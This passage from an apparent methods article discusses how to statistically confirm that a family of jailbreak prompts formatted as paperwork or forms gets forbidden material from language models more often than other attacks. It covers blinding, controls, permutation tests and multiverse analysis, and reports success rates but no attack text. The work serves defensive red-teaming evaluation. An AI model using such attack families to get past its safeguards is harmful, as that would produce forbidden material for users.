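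Much of this may be due to chance. A coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time. In the published results for the food task, 44 of 184 usable values (24%) crossed the threshold, so about 76% of false effects would disappear even if one model's result did not predict the next. Only two values reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the level for statistical significance. The study supports testing on something new, but it is weak evidence about prompts deliberately tuned to one model.

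Their median wait for a new model would have been 10.3 days. Waiting would not suit the analyst, whose claim is about the current model. If the attacks failed on the next model, that might be because the developer had fixed the weakness.

### Blind labels and random order

The labellers who decide which attacks belong to the family must not know which ones succeeded. Suppose a study compares 300 paperwork attacks with 300 others, and the true success rate is 20% in both groups. Of the paperwork attacks, 60 are borderline cases, and 12 of those succeeded. A labeller who knew the outcomes might keep those 12 in the family and move the 48 failures to the other group. The rates would then be 60/252, or 24%, and 60/348, or 17%, a gap of about seven points created by the labelling.

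Judges should not know which group each response came from, so the analyst gives them the responses without the prompts, in random order. A response laid out as a form could still reveal its group, so she also asks them to guess the group for 100 responses. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Blinding was easier for Jordan because the final request was identical in every condition. Two judge models saw only that request and the reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both agreed.

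The order of the runs matters too. Suppose both groups have a success rate of 20%, and an overnight model update lowers it to 12%. If the analyst sends the paperwork attacks on Monday and the others on Tuesday, she will find a false lead of eight points. If she mixes the groups at random within small batches over the two days, both will average about 16%. This is a real risk with hosted models. In Jordan's study, eight of the nine model names did not refer to a fixed version.

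Changes in hardware can cause the same problem for models that researchers run themselves. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies, names the graphics card and its driver. It allows one change before the replication begins and requires the run to stop after any later change.

### Controls that can expose a false result

For each of the 600 attacks, the analyst selects a harmless prompt of similar length, topic and format from the detector's false alarms. She sends these prompts to the model in the same batches as the attacks. The labellers find forbidden material in nine of the 300 responses to harmless prompts written as forms and in eight of the 300 responses to the other harmless prompts, so the format has little effect on their judgments. If the counts had been 30 and six, the format alone could have given forms an eight-percentage-point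 lead.

The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. In Jordan's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when asked directly, 0.3% after a harmless question on the same topic, and 13.8% after refusing a larger request. Refusing the larger request lowered compliance by 16 percentage points relative to asking directly, but raised it by 13.5 points relative to the harmless question. Jordan used the direct request as the baseline because the experiment tested whether making a larger request first works better than asking directly.

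Shuffling the labels shows what the analysis finds when there is no effect. The analyst shuffles the 120 successes among the 600 discovery attacks and repeats the search for the best cluster. In about 5% of shuffles, at least one of the 12 clusters has 18 or more successes. A single cluster named in advance would have that many in about 0.4% of shuffles, so the discovery result is weaker than it appears.

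She also runs the finished analysis program 1,000 times on the confirmation data, shuffling the group labels before each run. About 2.5% of runs should produce an interval entirely above zero. A much higher share would suggest an error, such as discarding unreadable responses in one group but counting them as failures in the other.

Planted groups show what the clustering can miss. The analyst adds prompts from an older attack family, which does not occur in the log, to the discovery data. She repeats this 20 times for each group size and counts how often the clustering recovers them as a group:

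| Planted prompts | Runs that recovered the group |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0 of 20 |
| 50 | 3 of 20 |
| 100 | 13 of 20 |
| 200 | 19 of 20 |

The clustering would probably find another family of 200 attacks, but if it found no family of 50, that would be little evidence that none exists. The planted family should also be about as varied as a real one, since copies of one template would be too easy to find.

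Tamkin and colleagues used planted categories to test Clio. Thomas and colleagues planted real effects by resampling the food logs so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of cases. Testing on the next model detected these effects about as often as retesting on the same model, so the protocol did not appear to make real effects harder to detect.

### The confirmation result

After registering the plan, the analyst opens the confirmation data and runs the test:

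| Source | Paperwork attacks | Other attacks | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 64 of 200 (32%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 12 points (3.5 to 20.5) |
| Email assistant | 23 of 100 (23%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 2 points (−9.5 to 13.5) |
| Both | 87 of 300 (29%) | 61 of 300 (20%) | 8.7 points (1.8 to 15.5) |

The claim holds under her rule. The lead is close to the 10 points she predicted and about half the 16 points seen in the discovery data.

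The result for the email assistant alone is inconclusive. Reporting that the family works in the chat app but not in email would be a mistake, because the two leads differ by 10 points with an interval from −4 to 24, which includes zero.

### Repeating the analysis in every defensible way

The analyst could reasonably have made other choices. A multiverse analysis repeats the test for every defensible combination of them. In her second analysis, a prompt belongs to the family if its embedding is similar enough to the discovery examples. She uses three embedding models, four similarity thresholds and three automated judges, which gives 36 analyses. The table shows for how many of the three embeddings the interval lies entirely above zero:

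| Judge | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the company's rules | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Trained classifier | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result holds in 18 of the 36 analyses, but the pattern is more informative than the total. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 60 paperwork prompts remain, which widens the intervals. The estimated lead is still about nine points with the first two judges, so the wider intervals explain most of the failures at that threshold. With the refusal-phrase rule, the lead is close to zero at every threshold. The family seems to obtain more forbidden material without avoiding more refusals, and she should narrow her claim accordingly.

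If the result had held with only one embedding model, she would have had more reason to doubt that the family exists outside how that model represents text. The 36 analyses reuse the same prompts, so they are not independent. She can check whether 18 is surprising by including all 36 in a permutation test.

The share also depends on which analyses she includes. Adding 12 more versions of the refusal-phrase rule would lower it from 50% to 38% without adding evidence. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) adds that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on chosen standards. She should therefore list and justify the alternatives in her plan.

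Few conclusions may survive a large multiverse analysis if the test is strict. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) repeated a published study in 3,072 ways, and only six matched the original on all four outcomes. About a third gave the opposite result on at least one outcome. In another third, at least one statistical model could not be fitted, which is stronger evidence of a problem with those analyses than with the original claim.

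The closest example of a multiverse analysis in safety evaluation varies only the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to 400 *HarmBench* requests. One judge model then classified them under 12 differently worded instructions with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% but was the highest of the six under every wording. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed with the wording. A claim about which model is worst therefore holds across all 12 wordings, but claims about DeepSeek's exact rate or the middle of the ranking do not. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate.

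Variation between versions of an attack can be a finding in itself, unlike variation between judges, which is measurement uncertainty. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single version of an attack failed on some requests where other versions succeeded. A developer who protects a model only against that version would leave it vulnerable on those requests. No published study of adversarial prompts appears to have varied embedding, threshold and judge together.

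### When there is no time to wait

When an attack is already in use, security teams don't have to wait for the full study. The 18 successful paperwork prompts show that the weakness exists, so the company can begin fixing it as soon as someone has reproduced them. Kaur expresses the strength of a reproduced success as evidence as one divided by the checking procedure's false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, a reproduced success is 100 times as likely when the model can produce the forbidden output as when it can't.

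The claim that the family succeeds unusually often needs confirmation, but the company can act on it in the meantime. On the first day, the analyst can report, "Exploratory: 18 of 50 succeeded, the highest of 12 clusters; we expect about 30% on retesting." This result justifies a cheap, reversible measure, such as sending suspected paperwork attacks for human review. It only weakly supports permanently blocking every prompt that contains a form, which would affect many ordinary users.

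Vaccaro argues that preregistration need not discourage unexpected discoveries, because researchers can still report them if they label them as exploratory. Vaccaro also rejects the objection that AI experiments are too cheap to be worth preregistering, because a fixed plan matters more when researchers can easily keep trying until something works. Preregistration still takes staff time, which may be hard to justify for a claim that would not change what the company does.

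If the company changes the model before the confirmation run, the run will measure the repaired version. A low success rate could then mean either that the repair worked or that the prompt family was never unusually effective. The company should keep a copy of the original model for the test, or at least save its responses to the confirmation prompts before making the change.
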